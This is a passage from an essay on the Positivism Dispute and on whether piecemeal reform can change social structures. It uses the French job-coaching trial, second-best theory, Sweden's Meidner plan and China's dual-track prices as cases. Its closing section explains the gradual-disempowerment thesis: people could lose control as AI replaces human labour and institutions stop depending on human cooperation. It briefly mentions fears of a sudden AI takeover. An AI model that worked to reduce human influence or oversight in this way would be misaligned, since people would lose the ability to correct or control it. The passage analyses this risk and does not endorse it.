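Despite the insults, the two sides agreed on a good deal. Albert granted that social scientists may keep ideas they cannot test, so long as they do not present them as tested theories about social reality. He accepted that norms guide research and that scientists have to make decisions, such as whether to accept a report of an observation. He had himself been recommending Gunnar Myrdal's criticism of means and ends for ten years. He even saw some truth in the charge that positivism leaves people's highest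 aims to arbitrary choice, provided it referred to the unreflective positivism of everyday life and not to Popper.

Habermas conceded more, or at least made his position much easier to accept. He said he did not object to empirical research and was not proposing a new method alongside it. He called older attempts to keep science out of whole areas of social life "abortive, even reactionary". He did not deny the difference between facts and standards, and he agreed with Albert that sociologists should try to get "more and better information" about regularities in social behaviour. But he refused to stop there, fearing that people with only technical knowledge would lose the ability to discuss who they were and what they wanted, and that myths would fill the gap.

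After these concessions, Habermas could no longer object to testing a claim about society wherever someone found a way to do it, and Albert had no reason to forbid people to think about society as a whole. They still disagreed about whether such thinking could achieve anything that careful hypotheses and open criticism could not.

Albert rejected Habermas's argument in "Behind Positivism's Back?" (1965), a rejoinder whose title turned Habermas's military image into a question. He maintained that Habermas was still attributing restrictions to critical rationalists that they did not accept, and had still not shown what dialectical reason could do that ordinary criticism could not.

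Habermas had said elsewhere that Marxism, properly understood, was a philosophy of history that had a political aim but that scientists could still falsify. In a 1968 essay, Harald Pilot asked whether the two parts of this description were compatible. If a philosophy of history says that a certain future is possible, findings can refute it by showing that the conditions for that future are missing. But they cannot show that people ought to want that future. Habermas needed a further argument for the goal of emancipation, and if he took it from the ideal of free discussion, he already had to assume that people should settle their affairs in that way. Pilot's criticism is more useful than the charge of immunisation because it separates a claim that evidence can refute from an aim that needs a different kind of justification.

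### Albert's account of rational politics

Albert also needed an account of such reasons, because if critical rationalists could say nothing about political aims, Habermas would have been right about them. In the 1964 essay Albert had said only that people can make practical decisions based on their situation and the consequences they expect. He developed the idea in his *Treatise on Critical Reason* (1968).

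The *Treatise* begins by explaining why nobody can prove an aim, or anything else, beyond doubt. A person who gives a reason can always be asked for another. The series of reasons then goes on for ever, returns to a reason already given, or stops at a statement the person refuses to question. Albert named this the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. He concluded that people should stop looking for final justifications and instead compare proposals by criticising them.

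People can use facts to criticise aims, even though facts do not prove aims. Albert connected factual knowledge with value judgments through what he called bridge principles. The best known is that "ought" implies "can". It makes no sense to demand something nobody can achieve, and whether anyone can achieve it is partly a factual question.

Suppose a party promises that no patient will wait more than a day for an operation. Hospital managers work out that this would take 6,000 more nurses, whom the colleges need four years to train. The promise is therefore impossible to keep next year. It may be possible in five years, but only if the government raises taxes or closes small rural hospitals. Supporters of the promise have to say which of these they would accept. Some may decide that a one-week limit is enough. People then have a better reason for holding the aim they end up with, even though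 nobody has deduced a value from a fact.

Albert also wanted people to compare institutions with others that could exist. A critic can make any hospital service look bad by comparing it with a perfect one. It is harder, and more useful, to show that another feasible service would treat more patients or distribute waiting times more fairly. He thought revolutionaries often skip this comparison because they imagine they could clear away the old order and build a new one from scratch.

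Albert's programme gives citizens a way to argue about ends, which fills part of the gap that Habermas had found in Popper. It also raises the question of who decides what is feasible. A finance minister may call a tax on wealth impossible because rich people would move their money abroad. That could be true under the present rules but false if several countries changed them together. Albert could answer that changing the rules is another alternative, and that people should estimate its drawbacks as they would for any other. But they would then need to know how the parts of an economy respond to one another when an important rule changes, and Adorno thought no experiment could provide that kind of knowledge.

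### An experiment that looked for losers

A trial of a French government programme for unemployed graduates shows how much an experiment can test. Private agencies gave each participant a personal caseworker, who was supposed to meet them every week, look for suitable vacancies and help with applications. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested whether the programme worked.

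Researchers would normally offer such help to a random half of the job seekers and compare them with the rest. Random selection makes the two groups alike, so a later difference between them should come from the help. But this holds only if helping one person does not affect the others. If a town has 100 job seekers and 40 vacancies, 20 people in each half would find work without a programme. Suppose the agency coaches one half and 25 of them find jobs, leaving 15 jobs for the others. The researchers would report that coaching raised the success rate from 30 to 50 per cent, but the town would have as many people in work as it would have had without the programme.

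Crépon and colleagues compared this possibility to "a game of musical chairs". To look for it, they sorted 235 local employment areas, covering about half of France, into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they drew lots to decide whether none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the eligible job seekers in each area would get an offer. They drew lots again to choose the individuals. The areas with no offers showed how job seekers fared when nobody near them received the extra help.

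The programme was for people under 30 who had at least a two-year degree and had been out of work, or short of work, for a long time. The main results concern 11,806 people who answered a survey eight months after the draw and had not reported a job at the start. The researchers counted a job as long-term if it was permanent or had a fixed-term contract of at least six months.

| Groups compared | Difference in the share with a long-term job after eight months |
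|---|---|
| Offered help, against others in the same areas who got no offer | 2.5 percentage points higher |
| No offer in an area with the programme, against areas without it | 2.1 percentage points lower |
| Offered help, against areas without the programme | About 0.4 points higher, which could easily be chance |

A conventional trial would have produced only the first row and made the programme look like a modest success. The second row suggests that most of the difference arose because the others did worse. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, attributes the small net effect partly to low enrolment in its summary of the study. Only 35 per cent of people who got an offer accepted it, and those who declined faced the same stronger competition as everyone else.

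Crépon and colleagues also roughly calculated the jobs gained and lost. For every 1,000 people who took part, about 36 had a long-term job after eight months because of the programme. The same areas had about 2,300 other eligible job seekers for every 1,000 participants, and about 48 of them lacked a long-term job because of the programme. The researchers warned against relying on the net loss of 12 jobs, because the estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero. If they had ignored the losses among non-participants, they would have credited the programme with 57 jobs. The participants' gains had in any case vanished within a year, as the others gradually found work too.

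The programme did the most harm where jobs were scarce. In areas with high unemployment, the researchers looked separately at people who became eligible between April and July 2008 and were searching for work after the recession began. Those who received no help were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job than they would have been without the programme. The researchers found no clear losses elsewhere.

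The evidence is weak in places. The 2.1-point loss in the whole sample narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The loss was clear among men but not among women, and the researchers had no solid explanation for the difference. They also expected losses to grow as agencies helped more people in an area, but could not show this. One reason may be that eligible graduates made up only about 19 per cent of young job seekers, so even large differences in the share of graduates who got an offer changed the whole market little. In the published article, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) nevertheless kept their verdict that the programme seemed to have had "very little net benefits".

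### What the experiment means for the dispute

This gives some support to Adorno's side. A reformer who followed a reasonable version of Popper's advice, changing one thing and comparing the results with a control group, could have declared success when the reform had largely moved unemployment from one person to another. This could have happened even if every caseworker had done an excellent job, because the error came from how the job seekers depended on one another. Nobody could have found it by studying the participants alone.

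Albert's supporters can point out that researchers did find it by experiment, starting from a definite claim about the labour market. In the standard economic model, employers create new vacancies when people search more effectively, so other job seekers lose nothing. Crépon and colleagues used a rival model, in which firms cannot expand so easily because they have a fixed number of managers or machines. Their model implied that some job seekers would lose out, especially in a slump. The results could have contradicted this, and an earlier evaluation of a British programme had found no significant losses of this kind.

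This is the specification Albert had asked for. The claim that "the totality causes unemployment" gives a researcher nothing to measure, but the claim that "help for some job seekers reduces the chances of others when vacancies are scarce" can be tested. Both describe how the parts of a society affect one another, but only the second could have turned out false in Lille.

The study also bears on Habermas's worry that social research serves whoever administers society. The French labour ministry paid for the research and supplied much of the data, yet the researchers told it that its programme achieved almost nothing and that European policymakers should be less enthusiastic about such schemes. But because they took the ministry's aim for granted, they asked only whether coaching put more graduates into long-term jobs. They did not ask why so many people were competing for so few jobs or whether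 a six-month contract was worth wanting.

### When there is only one society to observe

The second draw worked because the researchers could treat 235 places almost as separate small societies. They had to assume that the programme in one area did not affect people in the next, which seemed reasonable because few of the young people had to move to find work. They also had no usable data on ineligible job seekers, such as those without a degree, so some of the people who lost out may be missing from the figures. Better records could reduce this gap, and larger areas would capture more of the effects that cross a boundary.

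But comparing areas cannot test a cause that they all share, however the areas are chosen. A critic might say, for example, that unemployment persists because governments need to keep the confidence of investors. All 235 areas had the same national government, which borrowed from the same lenders. Researchers could not pick 47 areas at random and free them from this dependence, and they have no otherwise identical country without it to use as a control.

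Researchers can still break the claim into parts. They can study whether investors sell government bonds after a minister announces more public jobs, and whether ministers then withdraw their plans. They can compare countries that depend on foreign lenders to different degrees, or one country before and after it changed its rules. If investors rarely react, or ministers rarely give way, the critic is probably wrong. If both happen often, the critic has a good case, but a weaker one than a trial could provide, because countries differ in many ways at once and other things change while the rules do. The critic must also show that these links together account for a large part of unemployment.

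Some of Adorno's claims are harder to test. He believed that society shapes what people want and what they count as a fact, which would include the graduates' wishes and the researchers' categories. People can find evidence for this in particular cases, for example by showing that a want appeared only after firms began to advertise. However, there is no group of people unshaped by any society to compare everyone else with. A thinker may have good reasons for the general claim but should hold it less firmly than the finding about French job seekers.

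The lack of a second society is just as much a problem for Popper. He wanted governments to compare expected and actual results, but a national pension law or a new constitution applies to everyone from the day it takes effect. The government can compare the country only with its own past or with its neighbours, the same imperfect evidence available to the critic of investors. It can sometimes get better evidence by introducing a measure in a few regions first. It usually can't do this with a new currency or a change in the voting system, and these are the reforms most likely to alter how the parts of a society fit together.

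## Whether small reforms can change a social structure

A new voting rule can be a small measure even though it applies to a whole country. Before 1872, British electors declared their votes in public, so landlords could find out how their tenants had voted and evict those whose votes displeased them. The Ballot Act of that year gave electors a printed paper and a screened place to mark it. The Act cost little and left the land with its owners, and Parliament passed it as a trial that would lapse at the end of 1880 unless renewed. Yet it weakened one of the links between owning land and controlling seats in the House of Commons.

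On 1 January 1947, the British government took over almost the whole coal industry, which employed about 700,000 miners. This was an enormous step for a peacetime government, but many miners went back to work under the same managers, and their working day changed little.

The size of a reform and the depth of the cause it targets are separate matters, though both sides in the dispute often treated them as one. Popper argued for small steps because their errors are easier to trace and undo. Adorno doubted that reforms go deep enough, because he thought they leave structural causes in place, which lie in the links between institutions and in what those institutions reward. A reformer can take small steps and still target a structural cause. Popper himself allowed that a series of small reforms might change the class structure. But if reformers reverse every step that makes things worse, they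 may never change the structure.

### When each step alone does harm

Imagine a country where employers can hardly ever dismiss anyone, and where people who do lose their jobs get very little help. Suppose we could score the welfare of its people, and that the score is 10. The government can change either institution or both, with these invented results:

| | Little help for the unemployed | Generous benefits and retraining |
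|---|---|---|
| Dismissal is difficult | 10 | 8 |
| Dismissal is easy | 7 | 15 |

If the government only makes dismissal easier, more people lose their jobs and fall into poverty, and the score drops to 7. If it only improves benefits and retraining, everyone pays higher contributions, but firms still hesitate to hire people they cannot dismiss, so retrained workers find few vacancies and the score drops to 8. If it does both, workers can leave declining firms for growing ones without fear of ruin, and the score rises to 15.

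A careful reformer relaxes the dismissal rules, sees the score fall and restores them. She then improves benefits, sees the score fall again and reverses that change too. She measured the results honestly and each decision was right on the evidence, but the country's score stays at 10. She may conclude that it already has the best institutions available, because she has never tried the two changes together.

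This reformer wrongly assumes that a change which does harm alone will also do harm in combination with another. Better monitoring would not help her, because she has overlooked no effect of either measure. Her case differs from Habermas's displaced crises, which can mislead reformers who check for side effects in too few places.

### The theory of the second best

Economists have studied a general form of this problem since 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster first published *The General Theory of Second Best* (reprinted as Lipsey and Lancaster 1973). Economists had already worked out the conditions an economy must meet to be fully efficient. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that when some of these conditions cannot be met, meeting one more of the others does not necessarily improve the economy.

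In their argument, F is people's well-being, which depends on the amounts of n goods, and Φ describes what the economy can produce. At the best attainable point, Fᵢ/Fₙ = Φᵢ/Φₙ for every good i, where Fᵢ is the gain in well-being from slightly more of good i and Φᵢ is the capacity that producing it uses up. Suppose an obstacle forces F₁/Fₙ = kΦ₁/Φₙ for the first good, where k is not 1. Changing the amount of any other good can increase or reduce the harm from this obstacle, so the best amounts of the other goods generally no longer satisfy their original equations.

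For example, a valley might have only one paper mill. The price of paper starts at 20 crowns a tonne and falls by one crown for each tonne on sale. Each tonne costs 4 crowns to make and does 6 crowns' worth of damage to fishing downstream. The government can bring in competitors, charge for the damage, or do both. The table gives the output and the net gain to the valley, which is the paper's value to buyers minus the cost of making it and the damage to fishing.

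| | No charge for damage | Charge of 6 crowns a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| One mill | 8 tonnes, gain of 48 | 5 tonnes, gain of 37.5 |
| Competing mills | 16 tonnes, gain of 32 | 10 tonnes, gain of 50 |

Suppose a single owner controls production in a valley and pollutes its river. The owner restricts output to keep the price up, which incidentally limits the pollution. Introducing competition alone doubles both output and pollution. Introducing a pollution charge alone makes the owner, who already produced too little, produce even less. Each reform follows a sound textbook rule, but the valley gains only when the government introduces both.

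This theory is easy to overstate. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* notes that when two or more of the conditions are violated, removing one violation is not guaranteed to help. This does not mean that most single reforms fail. It does not support holistic planning either, since a planner may remove nine faults out of ten and find that the tenth now does more damage than before. The same work criticises the theory as an exercise in "filling imaginary economic boxes". The criticism is fair, since nobody has a table like the one above for a real country.

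The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when neither the best nor the second-best state is attainable, governments should still meet the ideal conditions piecemeal. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), Lipsey disagreed, because the effect of any one change depends on the setting in which it occurs. He had also argued, in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007), that practical advice needs narrower aims than the welfare of the whole community. Lipsey's position suits Albert better than Adorno, because reformers would have to find out which institutions affect each other in a particular place.

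### Ways of getting from 10 to 15

The most obvious way is to introduce a limited package of reforms. A government can change the dismissal rules and the benefits together and leave the currency, the courts and the schools alone. If the score then rises only to 12, the government will not immediately know which change fell short, but it can then vary one part at a time. Choosing the package is harder. Ten institutions allow more than a thousand combinations, too many to try. Reformers therefore need a theory about which institutions depend on one another, and the Frankfurt School's insistence on connections is of practical use here.

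A government can also make the changes one after the other and compensate people in the meantime. The order matters, because the score falls to 8 if the government improves benefits first and to 7 if it relaxes the dismissal rules first. Suppose the country spends two years at 8. It loses 4 points in total, then gains 5 a year after the second change, so it makes up the loss within ten months. The government could borrow to spare people most of the hardship in between.

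This means keeping a measure that has made things worse, as planners with a blueprint have always asked people to do. To avoid making the same excuse, the reformers have to say in advance how far they expect welfare to fall and when the second change will come. They could promise to withdraw the first measure if the score drops below 7 or if parliament has not passed the second within two years. They can then still compare expected and actual results, as Popper recommends, but for the sequence as a whole.

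The third way is to try both changes in one region, so that people elsewhere can see the result before they risk anything. However, firms and job seekers may move across the boundary and distort the comparison with other regions, which is why the French researchers had to compare whole employment areas.

None of this works if the people who could block the reform expect to lose by it. Suppose one group receives 6 of the original 10 points and would receive 5 of the 15 after the reform. The others could give it 2 points a year and still be much better off, but the group may not trust them to keep doing so. It may also value its power over the others more than the points. Experiments cannot remove these political obstacles.

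### Popper and Marcuse on television

Herbert Marcuse believed that capitalism would always produce such an obstacle. He had belonged to the Frankfurt circle before the war, stayed in the United States when Adorno returned to Germany, and became famous in the 1960s as the philosopher of the student revolt. A Bavarian broadcaster wanted him and Popper to confront each other, but they did not meet for the programme, so Franz Stark interviewed each of them at home. *Revolution oder Reform* (1971), an expanded text of the programme, dates the broadcast to 5 January 1971.

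Marcuse said that people should attempt any reform that might relieve poverty and oppression. But he expected reforms to reach a point where going further would threaten profit, on which capitalist production depends. The system would then defend itself, and people would have to ask whether a revolution was possible. Popper held that the Western democracies, despite their faults, were the best societies so far because they were the most willing to criticise and reform themselves. He thought revolutionary violence would destroy the institutions that made this possible.

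Other accounts make Marcuse sound more dismissive of reform. According to *Marcuse, Radical Politics and the New Left*, his experience of the German Revolution of 1918 convinced him that a real revolution changes everything, and he saw any reform that left capitalism in place as cosmetic. Goldmann (1971) recalls a lecture after the French protests of 1968 in which Marcuse warned against being satisfied with partial changes. His warning is compatible with what he said on television, since people can fight for a shorter working day without thinking it is enough.

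Marcuse also doubted that reformers were measuring the right thing. Marcuse (1967) told an audience that critics who argue only in technical terms cannot explain what is so terrible about a system that gives cars, television sets and houses to people who once lived in misery. To explain it, they need humanitarian ideas from outside the system. In the example above, he would have asked what the score of 10 leaves out. This is a good question, but anyone who asks it should also say what would count as a better score. Marcuse's own judgments could be surprisingly mild. In *Herbert Marcuse in 1978*, an interviewer reports him saying that the United States was one of the freest countries in the world.

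Marcuse's prediction about profit is more useful to a reformer than his general verdict on capitalism, because people can check it. They can look for reforms that threatened private control of investment and see who stopped them and how.

### Between reform and revolution

André Gorz, an Austrian-born writer in Paris, proposed a middle way in *Strategy for Labor* (1964). He distinguished reforms that accept whatever the existing economy can afford from "non-reformist reforms", which start from people's needs and give them more power to demand the next change. In his housing example, a government can subsidise private builders, who buy land from private owners at rising prices, or it can take building land into public ownership and let future residents help plan the estates. Both policies might produce the same number of homes, but the second leaves landowners with less influence over the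 next housing programme.

Gorz improved on the usual choice between reform and revolution by asking what each step makes possible afterwards. A reform that brings no immediate improvement may still be worthwhile if it removes the veto of a group blocking a larger one later. Reformers can make this testable by stating in advance who should gain influence over which decisions. But power does not always reach the people it was meant for. A housing ministry can ignore residents as thoroughly as a landlord does, and Popper's concern about how to control those who hold power applies to reforms from the left as well.

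Claus Offe, a German sociologist who had worked with Habermas, was more doubtful. In *Contradictions of the Welfare State* (1984), he argued that capitalism can neither coexist with the welfare state nor survive without it. Employers need healthy, trained workers and a reasonably peaceful society, which markets do not provide on their own. But the taxes and protections used to provide these things make owners less willing to make the investments governments depend on. Offe therefore expected governments to keep repairing the welfare state without being able to complete or abolish it.

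Rahel Jaeggi, a Berlin philosopher in the Frankfurt tradition, brought the two sides of the dispute closer together. In *Critique of Forms of Life* (2014), she treats ways of living, such as the modern family or the organisation of work, as attempts to solve problems. These attempts can fail by their own standards, and a critic should ask whether the people involved are able to learn from the failure. Suppose a city widens its roads whenever traffic jams get worse, and each new lane helps for two years before attracting more cars. The planners learn a great deal about building roads without asking why everyone has to drive to work.

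Popper could welcome revising the definition of a problem as a form of trial and error. Adorno could welcome it because the fault may lie in a whole way of organising life. It remains hard to know whether a city is unable to learn or its residents simply prefer driving. One sign of an inability to learn would be that the planners keep meeting the same problem and refuse to try a different kind of solution.

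### How much post-war welfare states changed

After the Second World War, governments in Western Europe and North America taxed high incomes heavily and expanded pensions, schooling and, in most countries, public health care. They did this law by law and left most firms in private hands, so their record is evidence of whether piecemeal reform can change a capitalist society.

Thomas Piketty estimated in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the richest tenth of Americans received 45 to 50 per cent of national income in the 1920s, 30 to 35 per cent from the late 1940s to the 1970s, and 45 to 50 per cent again by the 2000s. In Britain, Anthony Atkinson's estimates from tax records put the share of the richest hundredth at about 17 per cent just before the Second World War, 6 per cent in the late 1970s and 15 per cent shortly before the 2008 financial crisis, so the later rise reversed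 roughly four-fifths of the fall. In France, the rise after 1980 was much smaller.

Reforms were only partly responsible for the fall in inequality. In the United States, much of it happened during the war, when the government controlled wages and raised taxes sharply. In Europe, the wars and inflation destroyed fortunes that parliaments had not voted to confiscate. Piketty attributed the fall more to these shocks, and to the policies governments adopted in response, than to gradual democratic reform. Welfare states may have done more to keep inequality low than to reduce it.

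The size of the reversal is also uncertain. These figures measure income before tax and leave out many benefits, so they miss much of what welfare states do. The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter (2024) used different assumptions about untaxed and unreported income and found that the richest 1% of Americans' share of after-tax income had hardly changed since the 1960s. Piketty and his colleagues dispute their method.

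Popper can point out that elected governments restrained economic power for about thirty years without abolishing private ownership, which Marx's followers had thought impossible. A critic can reply that the owners kept their assets and could use them to campaign for lower taxes. The top rate of American federal income tax fell from 91 per cent in the 1950s to 28 per cent in 1988. But voters elected the governments that cut these taxes, and anyone who values citizens' ability to reverse policies must accept that they can also reverse good ones. The French figures also pose a problem for the critic, because France was just as capitalist as Britain.

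Inequality and social provision also changed in different ways. The richer countries spent a larger share of national income on public social programs in 2019 than in 1980, and Britain still has the National Health Service it founded in 1948. Offe predicted that governments could neither complete nor abolish the welfare state, which fits this record better than an account of simple success or failure.

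### Sweden's plan to buy out the owners slowly

Sweden had one of the most successful labour movements in the world, but its largest trade union confederation, LO, found that its wage policy had the unwelcome effect of enriching the owners of successful firms. LO wanted equal pay for equal work, whatever a firm could afford. Suppose one engineering firm could pay 60 kronor an hour and another only 50. If both pay 50, the first firm's workers give up 10 kronor an hour to its owners. Meidner (1978) explains in *Employee Investment Funds* that this restraint only increased the profits of successful firms and did nothing for low-paid workers elsewhere.

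Rudolf Meidner, an economist at LO, presented a remedy in 1975 with Anna Hedborg and Gunnar Fond. It aimed to support the common wage policy, counteract the concentration of wealth, and give employees more influence over the economy. The plan also had to protect full employment and investment without raising costs or prices. Each year, firms above a certain size would issue new shares worth 10 to 20 per cent of their profits to union-controlled funds. In *The Meidner Plan for Socialism*, Bruenig compares this to a corporate tax that takes no cash out of the company, since the new shares only reduce existing owners' stakes.

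At a rate of 20 per cent of profits, a firm worth 100 million kronor that makes 10 million a year hands over shares worth 2 million, so the fund owns 2 per cent of it after the first year. If the firm's value and profit stay the same, the old owners keep 98 per cent of their remaining stake each year, which leaves them with 0.98ᵗ of the firm after t years. The fund owns about 18 per cent after ten years and passes half in the thirty-fifth year. If profits are 15 per cent of the firm's value, the fund passes half in the twenty-third year. These results agree with the estimate of 20 to 35 years in New Politics' *Why no socialism in Sweden?*.

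A single transfer of 2 per cent under the plan would hardly change how anyone ran a factory, but Meidner wanted the whole series of transfers to end private control of large firms. "We cannot change society without also changing ownership", he told a union magazine in an interview (quoted in Westerberg 2022, *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*). Popper would have liked the plan's slow pace and attention to side effects, but he would probably have objected that Meidner had fixed the final goal in advance.

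Around 18,000 union members answered written questions about a first version, and many were enthusiastic. In June 1976, LO's congress backed the plan. New Politics describes an overwhelming endorsement, but according to the preface to Meidner's book, the congress accepted his report as a basis for further work and left details such as the rate of transfer open. Three months later, the Social Democrats lost power for the first time since 1936. nordics.info's *Wage earner funds in Sweden, 1960s & 70s* counts the funds among the causes, though nuclear power also divided voters.

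In 1978, a joint report by LO and the Social Democrats narrowed the plan by limiting the compulsory share issues to firms with more than 500 employees. Even so, the party leader, Olof Palme, did not want to fight an election on it. Business organisations campaigned against the funds with mass rallies, a method borrowed from the labour movement. In 1983, after returning to power, the Social Democrats passed a much weaker law on their own. It set up five regional funds that bought shares with money from taxes on profits and wages. The law capped the funds' total capital at 17.5 billion kronor and limited how much of a listed company they could own, so they could not take control of large firms.

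Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992) found in *Swedish wage-earner funds* that the funds generally met their financial targets but gave workers little influence over company decisions. Westerberg, who later used the funds' archives, concluded that they fell slightly short of the targets, partly because their boards lacked experience and businesses were hostile.

A centre-right government that opposed this gradual change in ownership took office in 1991 and abolished the funds. It gave their assets to research foundations and public venture capital funds, partly so that the Social Democrats could never restore the original funds. Westerberg notes the irony that money from a Marxist-inspired scheme helped finance the deregulation of Swedish welfare services.

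This seems to support Marcuse strongly, because the owners organised to stop a reform that threatened private control of investment. But they did so mostly through lawful campaigning and elections, and many ordinary voters also disliked the funds. Those voters had reasons to object to the design. Employees would have received no individual payments, because the dividends were to pay for training, workplace safety and other collective benefits, and power would have gone more to union officials than to workers. Many leading Social Democrats had never believed in the plan, and the economic troubles of the 1970s made any experiment with industry look riskier.

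Sweden never carried out Meidner's scheme, so nobody knows how it would have worked. The case mainly shows a difficulty with pursuing deep change in slow steps. Sweden held elections every three years at the time, so a plan that needed 34 years would have had to survive about eleven of them. Its opponents were strongest at the beginning, when they already knew what they stood to lose.

### China's two prices

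China changed its economy far more than Sweden did, and much of the change happened in steps. In 1978, officials still set nearly all prices and told state firms what to produce. Some advisers recommended freeing all prices at once. Officials instead used a dual-track system, which they extended to industrial goods generally in 1984 and 1985. Firms had to make their planned deliveries at the old prices but could sell anything beyond them at market prices.

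Suppose a steel mill has to deliver 100 tonnes under a plan at 500 yuan each. Each extra tonne costs 700 yuan to make, so the mill would lose 200 yuan selling it at the planned price and would have no reason to produce more. If buyers outside the plan pay 900 yuan, the mill gains 200 yuan on each extra tonne, and the factories that rely on cheap steel still receive their 100 tonnes. If the quota stays at 100 tonnes while output grows from 120 to 400, the planned share falls from 83 to 25 per cent without anyone abolishing the plan.

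Lawrence Lau, Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland (2000), in *Reform without Losers*, showed that nobody has to lose from such a system as long as the government enforces the planned deliveries. The old arrangement compensates people who would have lost from a sudden change. In the earlier example, everyone would keep their share of the 10 points while new activity added more, so no group would have to fall to 7 or 8 during the transition. By the mid-1990s, market prices applied to more than 90 per cent of retail sales, compared with about 3 per cent in 1978.

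China's leaders corrected a large mistake. In 1988 they announced that they would soon free most of the remaining prices. People rushed to the shops and banks, inflation rose above 18 per cent, and the government withdrew the plan. In *How China Escaped Shock Therapy* (2021), Isabella Weber argues that China's refusal to free all prices at once spared it a collapse like Russia's in the 1990s.

The two prices also caused harm. An official who could obtain steel at 500 yuan could resell it at 900, and anger at this corruption contributed to the 1989 protests, which the army crushed. The promise of reform without losers did not last, as state firms laid off more than 20 million workers from the late 1990s onward.

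China's success does not prove that gradual reform caused it. Jeffrey Sachs and Wing Thye Woo argued in 1994 that the structure of China's economy mattered more than the pace of its reforms. About seven in ten Chinese workers were in farming when the reforms began, so new firms could hire them without first breaking up state industry. In Russia, most people already worked for the state and had more to lose by moving to new firms. Vietnam, also largely rural, freed most prices quickly in 1989 and grew fast as well. The dual-track system also needed a government that could enforce quotas, and the Soviet government was losing that ability.

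The Chinese case does not fully support either side in the German dispute. It shows that small steps can transform an economic structure. But the Communist Party kept its monopoly of power, and Popper had expected governments that silence their critics to be bad at finding mistakes. China's leaders found some mistakes through local trials and reports from their own officials, but citizens had no safe way to report other mistakes and could not vote the leaders out.

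### Why the cases do not give one verdict

"Structure" means something different in each case. The welfare states changed how much people received but mostly left ownership alone. Meidner wanted to change ownership itself. China replaced planning with markets as the main way to coordinate the economy, but kept the same rulers. Someone who regards private ownership as the structure will say the welfare states changed little, while someone who looks at the support a sick or unemployed person can count on will say they changed a great deal.

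The reforms also faced different opposition in the two countries. China had no class of private owners who could vote out the reformers, and the reforms soon benefited new groups, some of whom then wanted further reform. Swedish owners would have lost a little every year, starting at once, while most workers would have waited decades for a noticeable benefit. This difference may explain the different outcomes better than the size of the steps, which were small in both countries. But the two countries also differed in income, government and dependence on foreign trade, so comparing them cannot show which factor mattered most.

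It would be better to compare many reforms by who lost at each stage, whether the losers could stop the next stage, and whether the winners gained enough, soon enough, to defend the reform. Marcuse's prediction would have to hold for reforms that threaten profit in countries with different constitutions and labour movements. One Swedish defeat is too little evidence for it, and China is a poor test because its reformers were giving more scope for profit.

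## AI-driven disempowerment as a structural problem

Rudolf Meidner and the Chinese reformers set out to change how an economy worked. Control over an economy can also shift without anyone intending it, through many small decisions that each seem sensible. According to the thesis of gradual disempowerment, humanity as a whole could lose control this way as people hand over more of their work and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI).

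*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradual loss of human influence that could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions and none plotted against anyone. Earlier writers on catastrophic risks from AI had mostly feared a sudden takeover by AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, after publishing a first version in January 2025.

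### Why institutions need people

The argument starts from the premise that economies, governments and cultures roughly serve human interests. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, grants that these institutions also wage wars and pollute. But on the whole, people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived under them.

People control institutions partly through explicit means such as voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions also serve people because they depend on people's work. A government that wants taxes needs clerks to collect them. If it gives an order that the clerks find monstrous, some will refuse, work slowly or talk to a newspaper. This limits what a government can do, even though nobody designed it as a safeguard.

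AI could remove a government's need for the cooperation of thousands of workers. Suppose a tax office replaces 5,000 clerks with software and 50 supervisors. Most taxpayers prefer the new office because it makes fewer mistakes and answers letters at night. Then a minister orders it to investigate only his opponents. He now needs only the 50 supervisors to cooperate, instead of thousands of clerks.

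The explicit controls, consumer spending and voting, weaken too. Customers influence firms by spending money, so they need an income. If households account for 70 of every 100 crowns that firms earn, a firm can hardly ignore what they want. If most people lose their wages and automated companies buy mainly from one another, the households' share might fall to 20 crowns, and many firms could prosper without making anything a person would want. Votes can also lose their influence while elections continue. 80,000 Hours imagines officials who discover that they do not understand the AI systems behind key services well enough to change them successfully. Voters could then elect a party that promised to run the services differently and find that it can't.

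AI may also worsen faults that institutions already have. A news company funded by advertising has an incentive to capture as much of its readers' attention as it can. Its editors share this aim, but some are ashamed to print a story they know to be rubbish. Software that selects stories only for the attention they attract removes this restraint. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to widen existing gaps between what institutions pursue and what people want, because AI pursues the institutions' goals more effectively.

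Culture has also been restrained by the need for beliefs and customs to leave people productive enough to stay alive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an outside reader's notes on the paper, calls this a great point. A community whose customs kept it from farming would have starved, and the customs would have died with it. Once machines do the work, a custom can spread even if it leaves people unable to look after themselves.

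These losses can reinforce one another. Suppose a government used to get 80 of every 100 crowns of revenue from wages and household spending, and now gets 80 from a handful of AI companies. It will take those companies' threats to leave more seriously. If they also run the services that give most people their news, a campaign to tax them will struggle to reach the public. Low taxes leave less money for people without wages, who then matter even less as customers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a process could become effectively irreversible.

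According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it, so relying on AI is not enough to make people powerless. Disempowered people might still be numerous and well off, and might keep their formal authority. The British monarch, for instance, still has to approve every law, but no monarch has refused since 1708.

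### A game in which restraint does not pay

A small game shows why people may not stop even if they see where this is going. Two competing firms each make a profit of 10 with human managers. Each firm pays its managers 5, and AI would do their work for 2, so replacing them saves 3. But each firm's managers spend 4 of their 5 on the two firms' products, so when either firm replaces its managers, both firms lose 2 in sales.

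| One firm's profit | Its rival keeps its managers | Its rival replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its managers | 10 | 8 |
| It replaces them | 11 | 9 |

The firm earns 1 more by replacing its managers, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both replace their managers and earn 9 each, though each would have earned 10 if neither had. Promising to keep their managers would not help, since each firm would still gain by breaking the promise.

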